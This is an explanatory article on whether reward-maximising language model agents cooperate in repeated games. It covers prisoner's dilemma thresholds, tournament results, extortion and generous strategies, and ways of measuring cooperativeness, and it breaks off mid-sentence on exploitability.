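# Are reward-maximising language model agents also the cooperative ones in repeated games?

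## What is a repeated game, and when does it pay to cooperate?

In a repeated game, the same players play for many rounds, and each can see what happened in earlier rounds. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, use repeated games to model situations such as a shop serving its regular customers or two firms watching each other's prices. More recently, researchers have put large language models into these games. A large language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue whatever text it receives. People call it an agent when it acts on someone's behalf, for instance by trading or bargaining. Such agents may well meet the same partner repeatedly. It is an open question whether the ones that earn the most are also the ones that keep cooperation going.

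### A single round

Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, which is usually credited to the RAND Corporation mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. In 1950 they persuaded a couple of colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later added the prison story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to free either one if that suspect confesses while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

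Researchers usually replace the prison terms with points. Both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and a player then receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, and the usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting earns 5 (T) instead of 3 (R) if the partner cooperates, and 1 (P) instead of 0 (S) if the partner defects. So a player who cares only about points should defect whatever the partner does. Two such players get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

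A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. In the public goods game, a social dilemma for groups, each member decides whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everybody. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a three-player version. A contributor gives up 1 point, and all three players, including the contributor, receive half a point each, so every contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

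Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and here both players would score more if they both cooperated.

### Repeating the game

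Now suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, which gives 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average: two when δ is 0.5, five when it is 0.8, a hundred when it is 0.99. A player can now answer what the partner did earlier, so a strategy is no longer a single move. It is a rule that picks a move after every possible history. Five simple rules recur throughout the literature (C stands for cooperate, D for defect):

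| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's last move. A grim trigger player cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every later round. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1.

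Take a selfish player who faces a grim trigger partner. Cooperating throughout earns R in every round that takes place:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

Defecting earns T once. After that the partner never cooperates again, and the best the player can do is to defect as well and collect P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

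δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Waiting a few rounds before defecting changes nothing, because every later round offers the same comparison.

Against tit-for-tat the player has one more option. A tit-for-tat partner takes a defector back after a single cooperative move, so the player can defect, accept one round of 0 while the partner retaliates, and then defect again on a partner who has returned to cooperation. This alternation earns

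T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²)

Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), steady cooperation is at least as good when R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, that is, when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3

There is no cleverer plan to worry about. A tit-for-tat partner's next move depends only on the player's last one, so the best reply is always to cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate. The expected totals against tit-for-tat are:

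| δ | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 |

At δ = 0.6, a player who compared only the first two columns would wrongly conclude that cooperating earns the most. Alternating earns more because the 5 comes first and few rounds are likely to follow. Over a long game, alternating would average only about 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from cooperating.

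The thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version of the game in which a player gets 10 for mutual cooperation, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator, x for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Here x is what a player gains in a single round by defecting, and both formulas reduce to x/10. The chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation therefore rises from one in ten when x = 1 to nine in ten when x = 9.

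### Why rationality does not settle the matter

These calculations also identify Nash equilibria of the repeated game. With the 5/3/1/0 payoffs, two grim trigger players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, and two tit-for-tat players when it is at least 2/3. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at every value of δ, because cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless only lowers a player's payoff for that round from 1 to 0.

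There are also many equilibria in between. According to the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, any average payoffs the players can jointly produce are the result of some Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the 1 point they can secure alone. For example, two players could both cooperate in odd rounds and both defect in even ones, each threatening to defect for ever if the other breaks the pattern. They would average about 2 points a round, and neither would have a reason to deviate.

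A stricter test, subgame perfection, requires the strategies to remain best replies after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone followed the strategies. Tit-for-tat generally fails this test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns punishing each other, and with δ above 2/3 the injured player would do better by not retaliating. Grim trigger passes once δ reaches 0.5, because the permanent defection that follows a breach is itself an equilibrium. Cooperation is not the only outcome that passes, however. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition with a high enough δ can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the single round, and they add that unconditional defection by everyone is still a subgame perfect equilibrium.

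No strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every partner, so a claim that a rational agent would cooperate, or that it would defect, is incomplete without an assumption about the partner. The best reply to a partner who ignores history is to defect every time, even if that partner always cooperates. The best reply to a grim trigger partner is to cooperate every time if δ is above 0.5.

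### When the last round is known

If both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, the argument for cooperating fails. In the tenth round there is no later round to influence, so both defect, as they would in a single-round game. Nothing that happens in round nine can then affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves defection in every round as the only subgame perfect equilibrium. It applies even if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, which is why experimenters who want to leave room for cooperation let chance end the game.

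The argument for defecting is much more secure in the final round than in earlier ones. In the final round, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. A player who cooperates there gives up 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. For every earlier round, the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, even after a long run of cooperation that contradicts that belief. A little doubt can be enough to undo the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues, in which a player who thinks that the partner might be playing tit-for-tat can rationally cooperate until close to the end. People in long games of fixed length do behave roughly like this. In a ten-round game, a points-maximiser that cooperates in the last round is therefore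 making a mistake, but it is not obviously a mistake to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect.

### How a language model plays

Researchers get a language model to play by writing the rules into a prompt and reading its answer as a move. Pal and colleagues described an interaction "over several rounds" with another agent and listed the points for each combination of moves. They then reported what both sides had done in the previous round and asked for a single letter. They called the moves L and R to avoid wording that a model might connect with the prisoner's dilemma. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B fifty times each in five situations (the opening round and the four possible outcomes of a previous round). How often a model cooperated in each situation describes its strategy, from which the researchers could calculate what it would earn against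 opponents it had never met. They could also check whether the strategy is, for example, a "partner", which cooperates fully with its own copy and against which no opponent can earn more than that copy does.

The method's five numbers cannot represent a rule such as "defect only after two defections in a row". In other experiments, the models play real games against each other. A model reached through a programming interface typically keeps no record from one request to the next, so each prompt has to contain any history the researchers want the model to use. Pal and colleagues included the full history in their ten-round games. Tewolde and colleagues showed the last three rounds, set δ at 0.8, and let all but one of their six model configurations reason in writing before choosing. Pal and colleagues also review a design in which a model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into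 program code, which plays the game.

Whether the thresholds above apply also depends on the prompt. A model told only that there will be "several rounds" has no δ to compare with 0.5 or 2/3. In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues stated the chance of stopping, using values that correspond to δ = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Of these, only δ = 0.5 gives a selfish player with a tit-for-tat partner a reason to abandon steady cooperation.

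### Four senses of "reward-maximising"

An agent can be reward-maximising because someone told it to be. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own total points, and Pal and colleagues tried adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" as one of several additions to their neutral prompt. Such an instruction doesn't change the model itself. Whether it leads to more points depends on how the model interprets it, and a model that reads it as "defect" will do badly with a grim trigger partner.

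Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's internal parameters after play so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. The simplest form is own-reward training, in which each agent learns only from its own payoff and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Tewolde and colleagues note that such independent learners tend to defect in single-round dilemmas. In a repeated game, defecting can also lower their later payoffs.

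Researchers can also judge agents only by results and give the name to whichever scores highest in a tournament where every entrant plays every other. Or they can ask which agents survive selection, usually modelled with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average, as if users kept switching to the agents that did better.

The answer to whether the reward-maximising agent is the cooperative one may differ between these senses, and a small calculation is enough to show it. Let three strategies meet at δ = 0.8 with the 5/3/1/0 payoffs, each playing the other two and a copy of itself. Their expected totals are:

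| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10.0 |
| Always defect | 25 | 5 | 9 | 13.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 4 | 15 | 11.3 |

Always defect wins the tournament because it takes 25 points from always cooperate. Under replicator dynamics from equal shares, it also grows at first, to a little over half of the population. But its growth shrinks the share of always cooperate, its main source of points, and after a few steps tit-for-tat scores more. In the end always defect disappears, and tit-for-tat makes up about 95 percent of a population in which everyone cooperates. An agent told to maximise its points and told its partner's strategy would defect against always cooperate and cooperate with tit-for-tat. A trained agent's behaviour would depend on the partners it had met in training.

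## Can the highest earner also be a cooperative player?

Always defect won the small tournament above and then died out under selection, because the field around it changed. Ten-round matches show the same effect in whole numbers. With the 5/3/1/0 payoffs, the player named on the left earns these totals over ten rounds:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
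|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Always defect scores 5 points against tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit-for-tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.

Suppose one player of each kind enters, and everyone also plays a copy of itself. Always cooperate totals 60 (30 + 0 + 30), always defect 74 (50 + 10 + 14) and tit-for-tat 69 (30 + 9 + 30), so the defector wins. If two more tit-for-tat players join and nobody changes strategy, always cooperate gets 120 (30 + 0 + 3 × 30), always defect 102 (50 + 10 + 3 × 14) and each tit-for-tat player 129 (30 + 9 + 3 × 30), so the defector drops from first place to last.

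In a field of *a* always-cooperate players, *d* always-defect players and *k* tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat finishes ahead of always defect by 16*k* − 20*a* − *d* points. Each tit-for-tat player adds 16 points to that lead and each always-cooperate player removes 20, so when defection scores higher, it is mainly because of the unconditional cooperators. The reward-maximising strategy therefore depends on which players are in the population.

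### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to send in programs for playing it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of 504 points a match. Two players who always cooperated would have scored 600 points each, and two who always defected would have scored 200 each. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect.

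Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it defects either as often as the opponent or one time fewer. Both players score the same in a round where they make the same move, and a player who defects alone gains 5 points on the other. Tit-for-tat therefore ties, or loses by 5 points if the opponent defected in the last round.

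In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) reranked the programs by matches won instead of points. Tit-for-tat won no matches and came last of 15, while the program with the most wins, 12, was among the bottom five on points. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.10). In a noisy 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more opponents tended to earn less.

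Rapoport and colleagues also argue that tit-for-tat owed its victory to the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the group winners to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won only 11 percent of these tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 percent. Those two seem to have done better by being nice until the last two rounds. Both beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which matches 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, one lone defection and a final round of mutual defection. Among programs that otherwise cooperate with each other, defecting near the end is about the only way to get ahead, though here it gained just a few points in 600.

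For his second tournament, Axelrod circulated the results of the first and kept the match lengths secret. Tit-for-tat won again, in a field of 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running and repeated that tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which can escape from mutual defection and stops cooperating with opponents that look random or hostile, won 31 percent. Borufsen's program might well have won the original tournament with different random draws.

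The field also cooperated often, at an average rate of 75 percent. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate with it. When the researchers randomly flipped one move in a hundred, average cooperation fell to 65 percent. Tit-for-tat, which cooperated 70 percent of the time, dropped out of the top ten, and the winner cooperated 61 percent of the time.

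They then ran the original programs against modern ones in a field of 272. The best of the originals, Borufsen's, came 16th. The winner, a lookup table tuned by an evolutionary algorithm, was again more cooperative than most, cooperating in 76 percent of its moves compared with a field average of 63 percent. But the leading strategies cooperated mainly with one another and appear to have exploited the weaker ones, which an average cooperation rate does not show.

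### What winners have in common

Axelrod had turned tit-for-tat's success into general advice. To test how well that advice holds when the competitors are chosen at random, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew line-ups of 3 to 195 strategies from a collection of 195. Each line-up played four tournaments, for about 45,600 in total: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. For their main results, the researchers kept tournaments with noise only if at most a tenth of moves flipped, and those with a random ending only if the chance of another round (δ) was at least 0.9.

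No strategy did well in all four settings. The researchers scored each one by its median normalised rank, where 0 is first place and 1 is last. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an early version of the study, tit-for-tat had a median of 0.34 in standard tournaments, while the best strategies had medians of about 0.01. Ten of the top fifteen had been trained against strategies from the same software library as their tournament opponents, which gave them some advantage.

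The revised advice reads as follows:

| Axelrod | Glynatsi, Knight and Harper |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious of the opponent's score | Be a little envious |
| Be nice | Be nice when there is no noise or the game is long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches, be generous when there is noise |
| Do not be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| | Adapt to how much the population cooperates |

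In standard tournaments, strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.32 between cooperation rate and normalised rank, where a lower rank is better). Cooperating reliably after a round of mutual cooperation was more strongly correlated with finishing higher (−0.50). In tournaments with noise, the correlation for the overall cooperation rate was +0.30, so more cooperative strategies tended to finish lower. Many winners were somewhat envious, in that they leaned towards exploiting their opponents but did not do so consistently. Glynatsi and colleagues think these winners may have exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. They base this on an earlier study of the trained strategies, because their own data do not record individual matches.

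The advice to adapt needs some care, because a strategy that cooperated at the average rate without regard to the partner would presumably do badly. Most winners did cooperate about as often as the average entrant, but a player who gives back what it gets will end up near the average anyway, and the researchers suggest that this helps explain tit-for-tat's early success. In their regressions, generosity (cooperating after being exploited) went with a worse rank in all four settings, though the effect was much smaller in noisy tournaments (a coefficient of 0.06, against 0.30 in standard ones). This supports being more generous under noise than elsewhere, but not being generous as a general rule.

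### Partners and rivals

Tournament results depend on which opponents take part. Theorists have also asked what a strategy can guarantee against any opponent, and two kinds of guarantee are important.

Against a partner strategy, no opponent can earn more than a fully cooperating copy of that strategy would. If nobody makes mistakes, grim trigger is a partner from δ = 0.5 and tit-for-tat from δ = 2/3, the thresholds worked out earlier. Always cooperate is not a partner, since a defector earns 5 a round from it. Win-stay, lose-shift also fails, but only narrowly. It alternates between cooperating and defecting against a constant defector, who therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3, the same as cooperation, but the 5s come first, so with any δ below 1 the defector earns slightly more than a cooperating copy. Of the five language models that Pal and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o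 and Llama 3.3 70B played partner strategies at δ = 0.99 (January 2026).

A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is. Always defect is the simplest example. A rival need not score highly, since two always-defect players are both rivals even though each earns 1 point a round. An agent built to beat its partner is therefore different from one built to earn as much as possible.

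Most strategies are neither partners nor rivals. But the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, who studied the two classes with Christian Hilbe and others, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that evolution always leads to one or the other. Murase and Baek (2020) write in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that partners do well in large populations and rivals do well in head-to-head matches. In a population of two, a player who earns less than the other loses, even if both have done well. In a large population, beating one opponent hardly changes the average that everyone else earns.

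### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a subtler kind of rival. Their extortion strategies hold the player's gain above P, the payoff for mutual defection, at a fixed multiple χ of the partner's gain. The table gives the chances of cooperating for an extortion strategy with χ = 3, and for a generous strategy of the same mathematical family:

| Previous round | Extortion, χ = 3 | Generous |
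|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 1 |
| Only the partner defected | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Only the player defected | 7/26 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 1/4 |

It may seem impossible for one side to fix the relation between two scores, but the proof is mostly bookkeeping. Let CC, CD and DC stand for the shares of rounds with those outcomes, the player's own move first. Over a long game, the player must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one. For the extortioner this means

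(2/13)CC + (1/2)CD = (7/26)DC, or 4CC + 13CD = 7DC

The extortioner's average gain above 1 point is 2CC − CD + 4DC, and the partner's is 2CC + 4CD − DC. Subtracting three times the partner's gain from the extortioner's gives −4CC − 13CD + 7DC, which is zero by the line above. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

A selfish partner then has a reason to cooperate. If it always defects, both players average 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points and the partner (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. The partner nearly doubles its score, and the extortioner earns more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. Someone who saw only the cooperation rates, 64 percent for the extortioner and 100 percent for the partner, might think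 the match was fairly friendly.

All of this depends on the partner yielding, and human partners in experiments don't always yield. Another extortioner won't. If each side's gain has to be three times the other's, both gains are zero, so two extortioners earn 1 point each.

The generous strategy turns the relation round. By the same bookkeeping, its shortfall below 3 points is always twice the partner's, so the generous player bears most of the cost when cooperation fails. A constant defector gets 1.89 a round from it and leaves it 0.78. But since the defector could have had 3 by cooperating, the strategy doesn't reward exploitation. Combining the two relations gives the averages when the two kinds meet:

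| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Generous player | 1.4 | 3.0 |

An extortioner earns 2.2 against a generous player, who earns 1.4. Yet against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. In a large population of the two types, generous players therefore earn more on average whatever the proportions, and under replicator dynamics they take over. But in a group of one extortioner and two generous players, all three average 2.2, and the extortioner falls behind only if a third generous player joins.

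Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that this holds well beyond two strategies, and that evolving populations tend to move from extortion to generosity. Tournament results support this. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from an earlier Stewart and Plotkin tournament to Axelrod's second, the generous strategy in the table above came first, with 2.83 points a round, and tit-for-tat came fourth. The winner cooperated in 93 percent of its moves, compared with an average of about 73 percent for the field. This is about as clear an example as the tournaments provide of a highest earner that is also cooperative. Extortioners usually do poorly in such fields. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest this is because they try to exploit everyone and cannot return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong opponent.

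### Friendly rivals

The generous player still loses to the extortioner. Could a strategy cooperate fully with copies of itself and also never score lower than an opponent?

The highest earner cannot also be a cooperative player if the game might end. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, or it would not cooperate fully with its copy. A rival must never earn less than its opponent, so it has to defect in the first round. If it cooperated even once with an opponent that always defects, it would fall 5 points behind and never catch up. If the game goes on forever and only the long-run average counts, those 5 points stop mattering. Tit-for-tat is then both a partner and a rival, which Murase and Baek call a friendly rival, so cooperating and coming out ahead are not logically incompatible.

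Mistakes, which already undo cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, make this much harder. A friendly rival has to forgive accidents and punish deliberate defections, although it sees only the moves, not the intentions behind them. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search for deterministic rules that manage this when mistakes are rare. None of the 16 rules that look back one round do, and only 8 of the 65,536 that look back two rounds do. About 7 trillion of the rules that look back three rounds succeed, which is still only one in 2.6 million.

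They single out one, CAPRI, because it can be stated in words: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment after your own slip, punish the other player's slip once, recover when either player cooperates after mutual defection, and defect in all other cases. If one of two CAPRI players slips, the other defects once while the first cooperates, and then both return to cooperating. Each has received one 5 and one 0, so neither has gained.

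Doing this safely requires three rounds of memory. Suppose the player defected two rounds ago while the partner cooperated, and in the last round the partner defected while the player cooperated. The partner may have been punishing the player's slip, in which case the player should accept it. Or the player's defection may have been punishment for an earlier defection by the partner, who has now defected again. The last two rounds are the same in both cases, so the player can only distinguish them by remembering the round before. A partner could exploit a player with a shorter memory by defecting twice for every punishment.

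A friendly rival such as CAPRI is sure to cooperate with its own copy, but not with every cooperative partner. If a CAPRI player defects by accident against a partner that always cooperates, the partner doesn't punish it, so CAPRI's rule for "all other cases" applies and it keeps defecting. Murase and Baek count this as an advantage, because a strategy that tolerates unconditional cooperators lets them spread, and defectors can then exploit them. Applying CAPRI's rules to a tit-for-tat partner shows that one accidental defection by that partner leads within a few rounds to mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake happens to end it.

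In simulated populations, CAPRI did well across a wide range of population sizes, payoffs and error rates, but the strategies it competed with mostly looked back only one round. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) studied whether friendly rivals would emerge when strategies with longer memories evolve, both in one mixed population and in a population divided into groups. In a public goods game, a friendly rival must look back at least as many rounds as there are players.

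## How is cooperativeness measured?

A cooperation rate can hide how an agent treats its partner, as the extortioner's 64 percent showed. Researchers have other measures, but these don't always rank players in the same order of cooperativeness. The examples below apply them to the earlier equal mix of always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, where each strategy plays ten rounds against each of the other two and ten against a copy of itself.

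### Cooperation rate

The simplest measure is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative:

cooperation rate = cooperative moves / all moves

Always-cooperate scores 100 percent and always-defect scores 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds against always-cooperate and against its own copy, but only in the first round against always-defect, so it makes 21 cooperative moves out of 30 and scores 70 percent.

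The 70 percent depends partly on the other players. Tit-for-tat would score 10 percent if they were all defectors and 100 percent if none were. Researchers can reduce this problem by having every model play the same fixed programs, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does, because these opponents can't adapt differently to different models. Even then, a player that cooperated at random in 70 percent of rounds would score the same as tit-for-tat does here, although its partner would have no reason to cooperate with it.

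Always cooperate and tit-for-tat differ only in how they respond to a defection. In self-play both cooperate in all ten rounds, so no measure based on those games can tell them apart. Yet experimenters often pair a model only with itself. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models in 10,000 games. An agent's payoff was almost uncorrelated with how often it cooperated (−0.015) but strongly correlated with how often its partner did (0.916). Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff, but an agent that tends to cooperate also has a partner that tends to cooperate, which raises it. The two effects probably cancelled out.

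### Cooperation after each outcome

Pal and colleagues measured cooperativeness in more detail with five numbers, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round.

They separate the three rules completely if all the situations occur. In real games, two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, and an always-defect player is never in a situation where it cooperated in the previous round. Pal and colleagues avoided this gap by describing the previous round in the prompt, though a model may behave differently in a real game with a longer history.

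Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a test of social behaviour in language model agents, reduce the numbers to a single difference, in which CC and CD are the moves of the previous round, the agent's own first:

cooperation drop = cooperation rate after CC − cooperation rate after CD

Tit-for-tat scores 1 and always cooperate scores 0. Always defect has no score because an agent that never cooperates experiences neither mutual cooperation nor exploitation. Grim trigger also scores 1, so the measure detects retaliation but not whether the agent ever forgives. Of the five small models in the study, Qwen3-8B had the highest score (0.93). Llama-3.1-8B had a negative score (−0.28) because it cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

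An agent's moves can also depend on its own previous moves. Han and colleagues found that these generally influenced their models' choices more than the partner's previous moves did, which would be strange for an agent that reciprocates.

### Niceness, retaliation and other traits

Axelrod described successful programs as nice, forgiving and retaliatory. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, turned these and two further traits into numbers that researchers can calculate from a record of moves. Four of them are as follows, with their values in the three-strategy mix:

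| Trait | Definition | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 1 if the agent is not the first to defect, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retaliatory | Share of the partner's unprovoked defections that the agent answers at once with a defection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Troublemaking | Share of opportunities in which the agent defects unprovoked | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Emulative | Share of moves after the first that match the partner's previous move | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1 |

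The score for the fifth trait, forgiving, rises when the agent cooperates again after a defection and falls when the agent keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperating.

Always defect gets the top score for retaliation because it defects after every provocation, even though it ignores its partner's moves. Both unconditional strategies also appear to copy their partner in almost two-thirds of their moves. The traits describe a record of play, and quite different rules can produce similar records.

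An agent is also more likely to count as nice when its opponent is hostile. Suppose an agent cooperates in each round with probability 0.99. Against an opponent that defects from the start, it only has to cooperate in the first round to count as nice, which it does 99 percent of the time. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it has to cooperate in every round, which it does in only 37 percent of 100-round games (0.99¹⁰⁰). Jung and colleagues instead record the round in which an agent first defects. This is informative for people, who typically cooperate for a while and then stop for good, but it was less informative for the models in their study, which often defected at irregular intervals.

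In a 2024 study, Fontana and colleagues had three models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated in almost every round against an opponent that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30 percent of rounds against the others. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving, and no model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory in the same setting. Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative. But always defecting is the best reply to an opponent that ignores history, so Llama 3 would have earned more by also defecting against the opponent that always cooperated.

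### Naming the strategy

Instead of measuring traits, researchers can ask which known strategy an agent resembles. A common tool is the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method (SFEM), which the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011 to study human players. It starts with a list of candidate strategies and assumes that a player makes the move its strategy prescribes with probability β and the other move with probability 1 − β. If a strategy predicts *m* of a player's *n* moves correctly, the likelihood of that player's record under the strategy is

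β^*m* × (1 − β)^(*n* − *m*)

The method then finds the share of each strategy in the population and the value of β that make the players' combined records most likely.

For example, suppose a partner defects once, in round five of ten, and the agent responds with one defection in round six. Tit-for-tat predicts all ten of the agent's moves, always cooperate predicts nine, and grim trigger predicts six. With β at 0.9, the likelihoods are 0.349, 0.039 and 0.00005. This is strong evidence against grim trigger, but tit-for-tat's likelihood is only nine times that of always cooperate, and the difference comes from a single move. If the partner had never defected, all three strategies would have predicted the same ten moves, and the data could not have separated them. The results also depend on which candidate strategies are included. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which applies SFEM to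 people playing with AI partners, includes only the most commonly observed strategies, because with short histories a long list can produce estimates that fit noise or that the data cannot determine.

A trained classifier can also identify a player's strategy from its moves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on games by simulated players that followed always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. The best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, was right about 94 percent of the time when 5 percent of the moves were errors. The researchers then applied it to language models, keeping only games in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for GPT-4o (34 percent) and Llama 3.1 405B (47 percent), while always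 cooperate was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32 percent).

The 94 percent applies to players that actually follow one of the four strategies. A language model might follow none of them, but the classifier still has to choose one. Han and colleagues, largely the same group, therefore began their later study by checking whether any of the four rules matched a game exactly. Most games matched none. These unmatched games produced 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat labels and 97.1 percent of the win-stay, lose-shift labels. The researchers now take a label to mean only that the play resembles that strategy, which also seems the safest way to read the earlier percentages.

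### What partners earn

Cooperation is supposed to benefit others, so another approach is to count the points a strategy's partners earn. Over three matches, the partners of always cooperate earn 110 points in total (30 + 50 + 30), those of tit-for-tat earn 74 (30 + 14 + 30), and those of always defect earn 19 (0 + 10 + 9). This captures generosity, but much of always cooperate's lead comes from the 50 points a defector earns against it.

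Joint payoff counts both sides. Researchers usually rescale it so that 0 means that both players always defected and 1 that both always cooperated:

rescaled joint payoff = (joint payoff − joint payoff if all defect) / (joint payoff if all cooperate − joint payoff if all defect)

In a ten-round match, the pair earns 20 points under mutual defection and 60 under mutual cooperation, which the rescaled joint payoff counts as 0 and 1. Averaged over the three matches, always cooperate scores 0.92, tit-for-tat 0.69 and always defect 0.28. Always defect scores above 0 mainly because a round in which one player exploits the other still yields 5 points, which counts as (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. Both players receive the same score of 0.75 for that round, so the measure doesn't show how they divided the points. In the version of the game where mutual cooperation pays 10 and defecting always gains x, such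 a round counts as 0.5 whatever the value of x. The rescaled joint payoff is then the average of the two players' cooperation rates, so it adds no information to them.

Exploitability is how much a partner who is out for its own gain can take from an agent. One way to put a number on it is

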